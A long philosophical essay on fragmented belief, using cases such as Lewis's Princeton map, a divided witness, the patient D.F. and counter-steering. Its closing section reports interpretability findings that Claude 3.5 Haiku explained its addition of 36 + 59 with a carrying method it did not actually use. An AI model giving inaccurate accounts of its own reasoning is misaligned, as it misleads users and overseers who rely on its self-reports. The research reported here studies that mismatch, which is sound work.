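The same prediction follows from the access table, and chess raises the same difficulty. A player can answer the combined question of how the pieces move and where they are, and each complete answer settles which move is best. On the simplest version of the view, someone who has answered a question has also answered every question that its answers settle, so the player would know the best move. Defenders of the view would have to deny that she has answered the combined question, even though she can recite the rules while pointing at the pieces.

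Impossible worlds solve the problem in a different way. If worlds can be inconsistent, there is one in which s1 is true, s1 entails s2, s2 entails s3, and s3 is false. The student can give this world some credence, and so be certain of both steps but not of the conclusion. But there is also an impossible world in which s1 is true, s1 entails s2, and s2 is false, so an unrestricted theory would also let her miss what follows by a single step. Skipper and Bjerring therefore limit the number of inference steps. A student who can take only one step at a time needs a second round of reasoning to get from s1 to s3. Of all these theories, theirs comes closest to measuring how far she is from the conclusion.

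*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* questions whether impossible worlds fit well with the idea that beliefs guide action. Its argument, adapted from Daniel Greco, starts from Stalnaker's account of belief, on which someone who believes P is disposed to do what would satisfy her desires if P and her other beliefs were true. In an impossible world, a street and a railway could be both parallel and at right angles to each other. Turning off the street at a right angle would take a walker to the railway if the two are parallel, but not if they are at right angles. We can't use such a world to work out what the walker believes until we decide which of its facts determine where she ends up.

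### Giving up fragments without giving up indexing

Most of these theories keep the main thesis about information access. Soysal makes knowledge depend on a task and a limit on resources, and Yalcin and Hoek make belief depend on a question. The processing account applies its own indexed definition of access to someone who knows what the formulas mean and which rules are valid. On this account, she can use that information to answer questions about meaning and validity, but not the question of whether s1 entails s3, and Elga and Rayo could say exactly the same.

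Impossible worlds are the exception, because they let a theorist describe the student with a single credence function. But the theorist would still need an index for Jack, who can say which apartment his neighbour lives in when given her name, but can't recall her name when given the apartment. He completes the same sentence in both cases, so a single credence in it can't explain the difference, even if the theorist allows impossible worlds.

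The rivals do give up the coherent credence function on each row. That function leads to local omniscience in Elga and Rayo's theory, but it also lets them calculate whether Watson should read Moriarty's note. Suppose the student has one minute left in an exam and can give up a mark for a hint about s1 and s3. Whether she should take the hint depends on how confident she is without it. The machine with the time limit stops when it can't find the answer, and Soysal's account implies only that she doesn't know. Neither provides the degree of confidence she needs to choose.

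## A street, a railway and a witness: people who act on conflicting pictures of the world

Jack couldn't recall a name and the logic student missed a conclusion, so both of them lacked access to something they needed. Other people get an answer every time, but the answer they get under one condition conflicts with the one they get under another. David Lewis was once in this position about the layout of Princeton, the town where he taught. He believed three things:

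- Nassau Street runs roughly east-west.
- The railway nearby runs roughly north-south.
- The street and the railway are roughly parallel.

By "roughly" he meant within 20 degrees. If the street is within 20 degrees of east-west and the railway is within 20 degrees of north-south, the angle between them is at least 50 degrees, so they can't be roughly parallel. Any two of the beliefs could be true together, but not all three.

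Lewis explained how he could have held all three beliefs by dividing them between two fragments. One, which we can call the street fragment, contained his belief about the street's direction, and the other, the railway fragment, contained his belief about the railway's direction. Both contained the belief that the street and the railway were parallel. Since neither contained all three beliefs, Lewis denied that he had ever believed the contradiction they add up to.

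He didn't record how he behaved at the time, so Egan supplies some plausible details. When someone on Nassau Street asks Lewis which way is north, he points at right angles to the street. When someone on the train asks him, he points along the track. Wherever he is, he says that the street and the railway are parallel, and he walks at right angles to one in order to reach the other. His access table is short:

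| Elicitation condition | Information accessible under it |
|---|---|
| On Nassau Street | The street and the railway both run east-west |
| On the train | The street and the railway both run north-south |

Egan considers the alternative that Lewis has a single, inconsistent set of beliefs. But it is hard to say what someone would do if he believed that Princeton was geometrically impossible. He might choose directions at random, or read up on unusual geometries. Lewis instead behaves like someone with one ordinary map of the town when he is on the street and a different ordinary map when he is on the train.

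### A belief Lewis never acted on

Lewis's division has an awkward consequence if fragments obey closure. The street fragment then contains the belief that the railway does not run north-south, because this is true in every possible world where the street runs east-west and the railway is parallel to it. By the same reasoning, the railway fragment contains the belief that the street does not run east-west.

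*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* objects that Lewis might never have acted on either of these beliefs. A fragment is supposed to guide what a person does in some possible situation. Yet Lewis might never have agreed that the railway does not run north-south, however often people asked him. If he had been on the railway and wanted to see the rest of it, he might have been disposed to go only north or south. The paper concedes that nobody knows enough about Lewis to say whether he was like this, but its argument requires only that someone with his beliefs could be.

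The walk along the railway is weak evidence, because a person on the railway is presumably using the railway fragment, which does contain the belief that the line runs north-south. A better test is what he does while using the street fragment. A tourist on Nassau Street might ask him for a sketch map with north at the top. Egan's version of Lewis believes that the street runs east-west and that the railway is parallel to it, so he should draw both as lines running from left to right. He would then be acting as if the railway ran east-west, even if he had never put that thought into words.

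A direct question is harder for the defender of fragments to explain. If the tourist asks whether the railway runs north-south, Lewis may well say yes while standing in the same spot on the street. The defender can reply that the question changes the elicitation condition, just as a question about "dreamt" would for the man with the crossword. The row for this question would contain the railway's direction and leave out either the street's direction or the fact that the two are parallel. This fits Lewis's answers, but the conditions now depend on the exact question as well as on where he is. With enough rows like this, the table becomes a list of separate dispositions, which was also the danger in Jack's case.

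Dividing the beliefs differently doesn't remove the problem either. Norby's example of Magellan, a man who is wrong about his town, is a variation on Lewis's. Magellan has the directions of two streets in one fragment and the belief that they are parallel in another. By closure, the fragment with the directions also contains the belief that the streets are not parallel. Even if Lewis had kept each of his three beliefs in a separate fragment, the one with "the street and the railway are parallel" would have contained the denial of the other two taken together. But it is hard to think of anything that denial would lead him to do, apart from agreeing with a sentence that expresses it. Elga and Rayo can explain a failure to agree with a sentence as a lack of information about the sentence, so this version of the objection is weaker against them.

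Lewis committed himself to less than the objection assumes. He admitted that his view of fragments as closed under consequence would need a strenuous defence, and his argument about logic required only that fragmentation help contain contradictions. He could therefore have given up closure within a fragment and explained the case as the paper does, by saying that he hadn't yet worked out what followed from his beliefs. Elga and Rayo can't do this, because the credence function on each row of an access table is coherent by definition.

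### Two witnesses

Elga and Rayo's main example of a divided mind is a witness to a crime. She confidently picks men with thin, bearded faces from police line-ups, but she also confidently helps a police artist sketch a man with a fat, beardless face. Suppose she is now at home and not thinking about the crime. How should we describe what she thinks about the criminal's beard, if we want the description to predict what she will do both at a line-up and with the artist?

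Drawing on the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, Elga and Rayo try the obvious answers:

| Description of the witness | Prediction for line-ups | Prediction for sketches |
|---|---|---|
| Believes he had a beard | Picks bearded men (right) | Draws a beard (wrong) |
| Disbelieves that he had a beard | Picks beardless men (wrong) | Draws no beard (right) |
| Is unsure whether he had a beard | Hesitates (wrong) | Hesitates (wrong) |
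| Is confused about whether he had a beard | Nothing definite | Nothing definite |
| Believes that he had a beard and believes that he didn't | Nothing definite | Nothing definite |

Uncertainty about whether the criminal had a beard would not explain the witness's behaviour, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that she is asked to choose between two men who differ only in that one has a beard, and that she knows one of them is guilty. Naming the guilty man has a utility of 10 for her, naming the innocent one −20, and refusing to choose 0. If her credence that the criminal had a beard is 0.5, naming either man has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5, so she should refuse. Yet she names the bearded man without hesitation. A credence of 0.95 would explain this, since naming him would then have an expected utility of 8.5. But if the stakes are the same when she works with the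 artist, her confidence there requires a credence of about 0.95 that the criminal had no beard. The two credences have to add up to 1, so a single set of credences can't include both.

"Confused" and "believes both" are better descriptions, and Elga and Rayo don't say that they are false. They argue that both leave something out, and they show this with another witness. We can call the original witness Ann and the new one Ben. Ben picks beardless men from line-ups and helps to produce sketches of bearded ones. He is as confused as Ann is, and if she has both beliefs then so does he. A detective who knew only that would be unable to say which of them will pick the bearded man tomorrow. The access table supplies what is missing:

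| Elicitation condition | Accessible to Ann | Accessible to Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the criminal by sight | He had a beard | He had no beard |
| Helping to draw the criminal | He had no beard | He had a beard |

We could add to "believes both" that when Ann looks at faces, she believes there was a beard, and when she describes a face, she believes there wasn't. That would distinguish her from Ben, but only by pairing each belief with an elicitation condition, as the table does.

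Egan points out that someone who thinks each person has a single body of belief can explain one part of a divided person's behaviour by her beliefs, but must explain the rest in some other way. Ann might believe that the man had no beard, and pick bearded men only because their faces feel familiar. That could be true of a real witness. But Ann's choice at the line-up is as deliberate as her work with the artist, and in both cases she is trying to help the police find the right man. We could instead say that she believes he had a beard and that her instructions to the artist come from some habit of description, and nothing in the case favours one explanation over the other.

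We can use the table only for the conditions it lists. Suppose a lawyer asks Ann in court whether the man had a beard. She is neither looking at a face nor helping to draw one, so neither row covers the question, and we can't predict her answer. If she had a single consistent belief, we could have predicted her answer from her behaviour at the line-up alone. The more divided a person is, the more conditions we have to test before we can complete the table.

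Elga and Rayo apply the same method to split-brain patients, whom the philosopher Thomas Nagel discussed in 1971. Surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of these patients' brains. Experimenters show one such patient a picture of a chicken on the left side of his visual field and, at the same time, a shovel on the right. When they ask what he sees, he says "a shovel". When they give him a toy chicken and a toy shovel and ask for the one that resembles what he sees, he hands over the chicken. His table needs one row for saying what he sees and another for handing over the matching toy.

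### What does Ann believe?

Ann's table lets us predict what she does, but people will still want to know whether she believes that the man had a beard. Lewis's rule for fragments suggests that a person believes whatever is on at least one row of her table, and in 1996 he tentatively proposed a similar rule for knowledge. The rule for belief implies that Ann believes that the man had a beard and also believes that he didn't. Many people would accept this conclusion.

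However, Elga and Rayo show that the rule gives an absurd result for the man with the crossword. Suppose that, on the row where "dreamt" isn't salient, his credence that it is an English word with that spelling is 0.1. Since the row is coherent, his credence that it isn't must be 0.9, so the rule implies that he is confident that it isn't. The rule therefore treats him like Ann, who really does act on both views of the beard, even though he has only failed to think of a word.

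Suppose instead that someone believes only what is on every row. The man with the crossword then doesn't believe that "dreamt" is a word, because one of his rows gives it a low credence. Lewis faced a similar choice when he asked what it means for something to be true according to an encyclopedia or a person's beliefs. If we count whatever is in at least one fragment, he believed that the street ran east-west and he believed that the railway ran north-south, but he didn't believe the two together. Believing two claims then doesn't guarantee believing their conjunction. If we count only what is in every fragment, it does, but Lewis had no belief about which way the street ran, even though he would have told anyone who asked. He thought both notions were legitimate and doubted that any useful notion could have all the features we might want.

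Going by the majority of rows won't work either. If a theorist splits Ann's row for recognising the criminal into one row for line-ups and another for photographs, a tie becomes a two-to-one majority for the beard, though nothing about Ann has changed. Egan makes a similar point about how widely available a piece of information is to someone, which he says we can't satisfactorily measure by counting fragments.

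Elga and Rayo conclude that the relation between tables and beliefs is too messy for a simple principle, so they rely on a rule of thumb that, for a person to have a belief, their table must predict enough of the behaviour that goes with it. They base this rule on Schwitzgebel's account of belief, which is also the source of the example of the beer in the fridge.

In the later paper, Elga and Rayo apply the test to a whole family of attitudes, including beliefs, desires, fears and suspicions. We may ascribe the family if it predicts behaviour similar enough to what the table predicts when combined with what the person values. This seems a better test, because a belief by itself predicts hardly anything.

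The man with the crossword now has the belief we would expect. He writes "dreamt" correctly, accepts it when other people use it, and would correct a child who misspelled it, so one blank crossword answer isn't enough to show that he lacks the belief. Lewis clearly believed that the street and the railway were parallel, since that information was on both rows. We can also reasonably say he believed the street ran east-west, because he acted on that belief whenever he was on the street, and the question would seldom have come up elsewhere. About half of what we would expect of someone who believes in the beard is true of Ann, but for the other half, the reverse is true. The rule of thumb therefore doesn't support ascribing either belief, or uncertainty, to her.

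Elga and Rayo's rule of thumb also handles Norby's example of someone who plays along with talk of a gold tooth. A rule that counts anything on at least one row as a belief comes close to implying that he believes the tooth is gold. Their rule does not, because playing along in one conversation is only a small part of what we would expect from somebody who thought the tooth was gold. But Norby set out to explain how Magellan can have three inconsistent beliefs. Under Elga and Rayo's rule, it may be unclear whether Magellan has all three, so a critic could say that they have changed the case instead of explaining it.

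Elga and Rayo don't say how much behaviour is "enough". This matters little for prediction, because we can use the table and ignore the word "believes", but it matters more when something depends on that word. If Ann swears in court that she believes the man had a beard, whether she is lying depends on what she believes, and a jury with a table that predicts everything she does might still be unable to decide whether she lied.

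### Juliet and the missing wallet

Schwitzgebel calls attitudes like Ann's "in-between belief". His best-known example, which Elga and Rayo quote, is a woman called Juliet. She has critically studied the research on race and intelligence, finds the case for racial equality compelling, and defends it sincerely and passionately. But her unguarded behaviour, her judgements about particular people and most of her spontaneous reactions are racist. When she helps to choose a new office manager, the black applicants will not seem to her the most capable, even if they are.

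Schwitzgebel argues that Juliet neither simply believes nor simply disbelieves that the races are equally intelligent, and that no other familiar category fits her either. Elga and Rayo find his argument convincing, but would add that a useful description of Juliet has to specify when she acts on each view. A man who sincerely argued that the races differ in intelligence but judged every applicant fairly would also have an in-between attitude. An employer would still much rather have him than Juliet on the hiring committee.

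This isn't really an objection to Schwitzgebel, who explains belief by clusters of dispositions and can describe Juliet by listing which of them she has. "In-between" would then be a label for the result, not a complete description. But the list must give the circumstances in which she does each thing, so it will contain much of what an access table contains. Egan wonders how different the two approaches would be, since filling in the details of either raises many of the same questions.

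Tamar Szabó Gendler proposed a different account of some divided minds. In one of her examples, a traveller has left home without her wallet and asks a friend to lend her money. When the friend hands over the notes, she reaches for her wallet to put them in. Gendler thinks a belief explains the request, which is a sensible response to the evidence that the traveller has no wallet. She attributes the reach, which is not a response to any evidence, to a more automatic state that she calls alief.

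An access table can represent the traveller. In the row for getting money, she has the information that her wallet is at home, and in the row for putting money away, she has the information that it is with her. But the table treats both rows as the same kind of entry, so it leaves out the contrast that interests Gendler. Elga and Rayo accept this, and take no position on whether Gendler's examples form a distinct psychological kind. They also say that access tables may not suit all of her examples, because some involve dispositions that aren't very stable, or behaviour that we can't naturally explain as a rational attempt to get something.

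The traveller can be compared with a friend of Egan's from graduate school, who was watching a film at home during a thunderstorm when the power failed. Since he couldn't finish the film, he decided to check his email, went upstairs and tried to switch on his computer. He knew that a computer needs electricity and that the power was off in the whole house, but he was following a plan that made sense only if the computer would work. Explaining the trip as a reflex or habit would leave out his reason for going, so a row without the information about the computer's power supply describes him better than alief does.

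Juliet is harder to classify. If she flinches when a stranger walks towards her, that resembles the traveller's reach for the wallet. But when she reads a pile of applications and ranks them, she is weighing reasons, as deliberately as in the trip upstairs. A single label for her attitude would hide this difference. To find out which account fits each behaviour, we would have to see whether the behaviour changes sensibly when she gets new evidence. For example, an applicant's excellent references might change her ranking without affecting how she feels when he enters the room.

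### Fire experts and the structure of memory

Ann and Juliet are imaginary, and Lewis is recalling his own mistake, but psychologists have also looked for the same pattern under controlled conditions. Lewandowsky and Kirsner (2000), in *Knowledge partitioning*, report two experiments in which experts predicted how bush fires would spread. The physics of these fires is complex but well understood, so the predictions can be judged against it. The experts were usually accurate but also made large errors, and which parts of their expertise they used depended on the context.

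An expert who predicts a fire correctly in one context but gets the same fire wrong in another must have the knowledge she needs and be failing to use it the second time. This inconsistency suggests a divided mind in a way that large errors alone would not, since those might come from a gap in her training.

A theorist who thinks each person has a single body of belief could still suggest that the expert wrongly believes fires behave differently in the two contexts. Her beliefs would then be consistent, but one of them would be false. One way to test this is to ask her whether the context affects how the fire burns. If she says it does, she has a false theory of fire. If she says it doesn't, but her predictions still change with the context, she is more like Lewis.

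Elga and Rayo cite these experiments as evidence of fragmented representations, along with two later papers by Stephan Lewandowsky, Michael Kalish and colleagues, from 2002 and 2004. Those papers are about function learning, in which people learn how one quantity depends on another. Elga and Rayo also cite Barbara Tversky's research on distortions in people's mental maps, which bears more directly on Lewis's kind of mistake.

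Access tables leave open whether fragments are parts of the mind. In *The Fragmentation of Belief*, however, Joseph Bendaña and Eric Mandelbaum require fragments to correspond to the way people actually store mental representations. This goes beyond Elga and Rayo's own project, though they call it a worthy cognitive-science defence of fragmentation.

Two of the phenomena that Bendaña and Mandelbaum discuss, as Egan describes them, concern how beliefs change. New information often becomes available for some purposes and not others. If a person's mind contains several separate records on the same subject, the information may have reached only some of them. People are also bad at giving up conclusions when they learn that the information behind them was wrong. Suppose you hear that your local station has closed, so you decide to drive to work on Monday and arrange to give a colleague a lift.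 When you find out that the report was wrong, you stop believing that the station has closed, but you may still assume that you will be driving on Monday. Separate records would explain this too, if the correction reached the record containing your belief about the station but not the one containing your plans.

There is an alternative to the second of these explanations. A person with a single store of beliefs could make the same mistake if she kept her conclusions but no record of her reasons for them, because she couldn't tell which conclusions to withdraw. The failure to undo old conclusions is therefore good evidence that corrections don't spread automatically, but weaker evidence that the mind has separate compartments.

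Norby's argument that cues cut across memory systems is a reason to doubt that fragments are compartments. Someone might believe that octopuses have eight legs, that they are not arachnids, and that every creature with eight legs is an arachnid. Her beliefs are as inconsistent as Lewis's were, and she may fail to notice for the same reason, yet all three could be in a single memory system for animals. Norby also rejects the suggestion that a fragment is a network of associated memories. Associations may be temporary, depend on the context, or be stronger in one direction than the other, so they don't divide memories into stable groups.

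Bendaña and Mandelbaum could answer that the mind has finer divisions than these large memory systems. Egan suspects that their proposal can't easily explain how people use conflicting information to do two things at once, because it seems to tie fragments to contexts. Ann would be an example if she could look at a line-up while telling an artist what to draw. An access table can have a row for each task, whereas a theory of stores would have to explain how two stores can guide her at once.

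### When a divided mind does better

Egan argued in 2008 that having unified beliefs isn't always an advantage, at least for creatures that perceive the world as we do, even if it seems obvious that Ann would be better off with a single view of the criminal's face. People form many beliefs immediately from what they see and hear, and some of these are wrong. Fragmentation can limit the damage by stopping a false belief from combining with other beliefs to produce more false ones, and by restricting how much of the person's behaviour the false belief guides.

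A passenger is sitting on a stationary train when the train beside it starts to move, and she briefly believes that her own train is leaving. If this belief immediately spread through her whole mind, she might conclude that she had missed her chance to get off, and she might ring a friend to say so. If it stays in one fragment, she may only grip the armrest. The risk of relying on a false belief grows with the number of beliefs she combines. Suppose that each belief she gets from her senses has a 5% chance of being false, independently of the others. If she draws a conclusion from ten of them, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95 to the power of 10, or about 60%.

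Egan compares states that a person could really be in. Suppose her evidence supports P, but an unreliable process has made her believe not-P. If her mind were unified, she would believe not-P for every purpose. If it is divided, one fragment contains not-P but another can still contain P, so at least part of her mind fits the evidence. A unified mind that believed P would be better than either, but that isn't possible in the cases Egan discusses, because the faulty process will produce the false belief whatever the person does.

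A critic could therefore deny that perception produces beliefs directly. On this view, the passenger only has the impression that her train is moving, and she can reject it before she believes it. She would then have no false belief to keep apart from her other beliefs, so explaining her case would not require a divided mind. Egan's argument is strongest if people automatically believe what they seem to see and correct the belief only afterwards.

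He has another argument that doesn't depend on perception. A student might come out of a philosophy class convinced that nothing causes anything else. If she believed this in every situation, she could hardly play billiards. She might do best to let the conclusion guide what she says in seminars and rely on her ordinary beliefs everywhere else. Egan credits Carolina Flores with noticing that what is best for someone to act on can differ from what her evidence supports. Even if the evidence strongly supports the student's conclusion, she may be better off rarely acting on it. Similarly, an animal may do well to act as if a predator is nearby when there probably isn't one, since running away for nothing does it much less harm than being eaten would.

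None of these arguments helps Ann. Her mind doesn't protect her from an unreliable belief, because she acts on both of her conflicting views with complete confidence, and at least one of them is wrong. Egan says that a good division should also give people the right information in the right place. Someone who can recall the streets of Baltimore only when she is there, and those of New Brunswick only when she is there, is hardly worse off. If she could recall each city's streets only when she was in the other city, she would constantly get lost. Egan isn't sure whether to call this a failure of rationality, but it would certainly be a failure of some kind.

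Someone who discovers that her beliefs conflict also has to decide what to do about it. Elga and Rayo's model of thinking doesn't cover this, because it describes only how people gain logical information. Lewis's two rows conflicted about Princeton, but each was internally consistent, so no amount of logical information would have resolved the conflict. Egan calls resolving such conflicts defragmentation, and says that we have no general account of how to do it well. One reasonable method is to compare the evidence for the conflicting beliefs and drop the one with less support.

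When Lewis put his beliefs together, he kept the one that both fragments contained, that the street and the railway were parallel, and gave up both beliefs about direction. He came to think that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast-southwest. If he was right, keeping one fragment and discarding the other would have left him wrong about the direction of each by about 45 degrees.

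## The slot, the bicycle and the sum: doing something without being able to say how

D.F. can post a card through a slanted slot, but she can't say which way the slot slants or show its angle by turning a card in her hand. Near-fatal carbon monoxide poisoning in 1988, when she was 34, left her with visual form agnosia, an inability to identify things by their shape. Whitwell, Milner and Goodale report in *The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis* (2014) that she could no longer recognise even her husband by sight, though she could still see colours and textures fairly well.

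Milner, Perrett and colleagues (1991), in *Perception and action in 'visual form agnosia'*, reported that she could use visual patterns surprisingly well to control her hand. In one test, she faced an upright disc with a large slot, which they set at random angles. Milner (2017), in *How do the two visual streams interact with each other?*, recalls that her attempts to report the angle had little or no connection with the real one. But she had no difficulty putting her hand or a card through the slot from an arm's length away. Video recordings showed her hand starting to turn the right way as soon as it moved, so she wasn't finding the angle by bumping into the disc.

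Hesse and Schenk (2014), in *Delayed action does not always require the ventral stream*, repeated the test with motion tracking when D.F. was 57. Their slot was vertical or tilted by 22.5, 45 or 67.5 degrees, and the card always started horizontal, so she had to turn it every time. They measured the card's angle 2 cm before it reached the slot, too early for touch to help on that attempt. Over blocks of 32 attempts she was about as accurate as ten healthy women of similar age, even when goggles cut off her view three seconds before the signal to move. Then they asked her to hold the card beside the slot and turn it to the same angle. She did far worse than the other women, although she could see the slot and her hand throughout.

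Elga and Rayo describe a patient like D.F. with a table of two rows. For a diagonal slot, it looks like this:

| Elicitation condition | Information accessible under it |
|---|---|
| Shows the slot's angle by turning a card | Nothing about the angle |
| Posts the card through the slot | The slot is diagonal |

D.F.'s two rows concern the same fact about the slot and differ only in how she has to answer, whereas Jack's differed in what someone asked him.

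### Did touch give her the answer?

Much of the later argument about D.F. concerns grasping. In *A neurological dissociation between perceiving objects and grasping them*, Goodale, Milner and colleagues (1991) found that her hand movements were strikingly accurate when she reached for objects whose shape and size she couldn't perceive. Her finger and thumb opened to suit the width of a block she was about to pick up, but she could only guess when she tried to show its width with the same finger and thumb.

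Picking up a block lets a person feel how wide it is, which only estimating its width does not. Schenk (2012), in *No dissociation between perception and action in patient DF*, suggested that this was why D.F. did better at grasping than at estimating. He had her reach behind a mirror for cylinders that she saw reflected in it. She adjusted her grip normally when there was a matching cylinder behind the mirror, but her performance got much worse when there was nothing there to grasp.

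Whitwell, Milner and colleagues replied in *DF's Visual Brain in Action* with a version of the experiment in which the hidden cylinder was always 4.8 cm across, while the one in the mirror was 3.5, 4.8 or 6 cm across. D.F. therefore couldn't tell by touch which cylinder she was looking at, yet she adjusted her grip to its width as well as other people did. They also let her pick up blocks just after she had estimated their widths, and her estimates didn't improve. In their view, a grasp that closes on empty air becomes a mime, and people can mime a grasp only if they have perceived the object's shape.

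They also complained that Schenk's cylinders differed in overall size, which could have helped D.F. to judge their widths, but they had used similar cylinders in their own mirror experiment. Their follow-up, *DF's Visual Brain in Action II*, used blocks that differed in width but not in area, and again found that the gap between her grasping and her estimates didn't depend on touch agreeing with vision. A touch of almost any kind may be enough for her to adjust her grip normally. D.F. had once reached for an imaginary copy of a block, 7.5 cm to one side of the real one, so that her fingers met only the table. *Real-time vision, tactile cues, and visual form agnosia* (Whitwell, Ganel and colleagues, 2015) compared those results with a new control group and found that she had done so.

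Touch is even less likely to explain the posting. In a second experiment, Hesse and Schenk replaced the slot with a white bar on a computer screen, so that the card hit the glass whatever its angle. D.F. was still as accurate as the controls when the goggles were shut during the movement. Hesse and Schenk add that Schenk meant his 2012 claim to cover grasping, not everything D.F. did.

Both rows of the table therefore still hold despite the dispute, although the posting row needs some qualification. Whitwell and colleagues report that D.F. posted slightly less accurately than a new group of 20 controls. When Milner and his collaborators gave her a T-shaped object to post through a T-shaped hole, she succeeded about half the time, and when she failed she was nearly always wrong by about 90 degrees. If she had no information about the hole, her errors would have been spread over every angle.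 It seems that she could line the object up with one bar of the T but couldn't tell which bar it was. The row for posting the T should therefore list the direction of one edge, but not the shape of the hole.

How to label the rows is less certain. Schenk, in *An allocentric rather than perceptual deficit in patient DF*, found that DF did well when a task required the position of something relative to her hand, and badly when it required the position of one object relative to another, whether she had to move or make a judgement. Suppose someone asks her to say which of two lights is nearer to her hand. We should expect her to fail if the rows are for acting and reporting, but to succeed if they are for hand-centred and object-centred tasks.

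Researchers also disagree about which parts of her brain were damaged. Milner and Goodale explained her abilities by dividing the visual system into a ventral stream for perception, which she had lost, and a dorsal stream for guiding action, which she had kept. But Schenk and Hesse (2017), in *Do we have distinct systems for immediate and delayed actions?*, point out that nearly all the visual areas measured in a later scan were thinner than normal. Hesse, Ball and Schenk (2014), in *Pointing in Visual Periphery*, found that she made large errors when pointing at targets away from the centre of her vision, and concluded that both streams were damaged. This dispute doesn't affect the access table, which is neutral about mental mechanisms.

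### Shoelaces and handlebars

People with healthy brains have similar gaps. Elga and Rayo ask whether your usual way of tying your shoes involves looping the lace around your right thumb. Many people can't answer immediately, although they must have the information or they couldn't tie their shoes. They have to tie a shoe, or imagine tying one, and notice what their thumb does. D.F. may get information in a similar way. Schenk and Milner found in *Concurrent visuomotor behaviour improves form discrimination in a patient* that she was better at telling shapes apart while she was making a movement.

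Cycling provides a different kind of example. To turn right on a bicycle, you typically start by steering left. This moves the wheels to the left underneath you, so that you and the bicycle lean to the right, and you can then steer into the turn. Motorcyclists call it counter-steering. Every competent cyclist does it, but Elga and Rayo say that most would tell a learner the opposite:

| Elicitation condition | Information accessible under it |
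|---|---|
| Turning right on a bicycle | To turn right, first steer left |
| Explaining how to turn right | To turn right, first steer right |

D.F. resembles Jack because one of her rows is blank. The cyclist's rows conflict, like those of Ann, the witness who picks bearded men from line-ups but helps to draw beardless ones. This difference affects how each of them should bet. Suppose D.F. knows that the slot is at one of four angles and gives each a credence of 0.25. If she wins £10 for naming the right angle and loses £10 for naming a wrong one, the bet's expected value is 0.25 × £10 − 0.75 × £10 = −£5, so she should refuse it. If the cyclist has a credence of 0.95 that the handlebars first turn right, he will value a bet on that at the same stakes at 0.95 × £10 − 0.05 × £10 = £9, so he should accept it, although he will lose. D.F. also has a reason to ask someone else about the angle,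 while the cyclist has no reason to think he needs to check.

It is harder to show that the cyclist has the correct information than that D.F. does. She turns her wrist differently when the slot is at a different angle, so her movement clearly depends on the angle. Bicycles always work in the same way, so a critic could say that the cyclist has only a fixed habit of moving his arms. The best reply is that if he had grown up with bicycles that leaned the other way when he steered left, he would have fallen off until he learned to do something else. His movements therefore depend on how bicycles behave, but they adjust over months or years of practice, whereas D.F.'s wrist responds in under a second.

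### Knowing how and knowing that

In everyday English, the cyclist knows how to turn right although he doesn't know that turning right begins with steering left. A physicist who has never ridden a bicycle may know this and still not know how to turn. Elga and Rayo suggest that knowing how to do something and knowing that something is true might differ in the uses for which a person has information available. The cyclist can use the information about steering to ride, while the physicist can use it to explain how a bicycle turns.

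Philosophers have long disagreed about whether knowing how is a kind of knowing that. Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that it is not. If people could act skilfully only by first consulting a truth about how to act, they would have to consult that truth skilfully too, which would mean consulting another truth, and so on without end. In 2001, Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson defended the opposite view. On their account, someone who knows how to ride a bicycle knows, of some way of riding, that it is a way to ride a bicycle. A physicist who cannot ride may know this too, so they add that the rider must think of that way of riding under a "practical" mode of presentation.

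Elga and Rayo think both sides can accept their suggestion. A follower of Ryle can accept it because the riding row of the access table records only that the cyclist is disposed to ride in a way that suits how bicycles behave, not that he consults anything. Stanley and Williamson can accept it too, by saying that to have information under a practical mode of presentation is to have it available for certain actions. Elga and Rayo treated modes of presentation similarly in Jack's case, as conditions under which he could use what he knew.

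However, the table doesn't settle the original dispute, because it leaves open whether information that someone can use only on a bicycle counts as knowledge of a fact. If a practical mode of presentation is just availability for riding, a follower of Ryle will say that the ability to ride fully explains the riding and the known truth adds nothing. Stanley and Williamson can reply that the rider still has a truth available.

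A more serious worry is that a skill may need more than information. Two darts players may both have information available as they throw about where the target is and how hard to throw. If one has an unsteady hand, she will score lower, and nothing in her table explains why. Defenders of the suggestion could say that a steady hand isn't part of knowing how, since a pianist who breaks her arm still knows how to play the piano. But this reply doesn't account for practice. A player who trains for a year becomes more consistent, and most people would say she has learned something, even though she could have described the right throw on her first day.

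Practice may often give her more precise information that is available only for throwing. But if our only evidence for this information is that her darts land closer together, it explains her improvement no better than the salience of "dreamt" explained why someone solved the crossword. To avoid this, we need a way to vary the information separately from the skill, and D.F.'s case provides one. Whitwell and colleagues report that when asked to open her finger and thumb by 5 cm with her eyes closed, she is as accurate as anyone else, but she can't do the same for a 5 cm block in plain view. Her hand can make the movement, so what she lacks is information about the block. The unsteady darts player has the information but lacks the control, so it seems that information explains part of what a skilled person can do and control of the body explains another part.

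### 36 + 59

Language models also do things that they describe wrongly. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, adds two-digit numbers (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). They built a simplified copy of the model out of "features", components that each respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 9. They then traced which features led to the answer.

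For 36 + 59, researchers found two calculations running side by side in the model. One added something near 36 to something near 60 and got a rough total near 92. The other dealt only with the last digits. The model had in effect memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is nearest to 92 is 95, so the two results together give the right answer. The model didn't need to carry a 1 from the ones to the tens, as children learn to do at school, because the rough total had already put the answer in the nineties.

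Then they asked the model for 36 + 59 in a conversation, got 95, and asked how it had reached that answer. The reply was that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9 in the tens column. The researchers traced the 95 in this conversation too and found the same features as before, so the model had not switched to the school method.

This is one sum in one model, and the tracing is incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try. But they also tested the last-digit step directly. The feature that responds to 6 and 9 also helps the model predict the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When they replaced that feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model's prediction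 changed from 1995 to 1998.

Other models don't seem to add the way schools teach either. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes an addition mechanism in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B that works on circular representations of numbers. IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, describes work at MIT in which models represented numbers as helices and added them by rotating the helices.

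The sum differs from counter-steering, although in both cases the explanation doesn't match the performance. The cyclist's explanation is wrong about bicycles, so a learner who followed it exactly would start to lean the wrong way. The model's explanation is wrong only about what the model did, because the method it describes is correct arithmetic and anyone who follows it will get 95.

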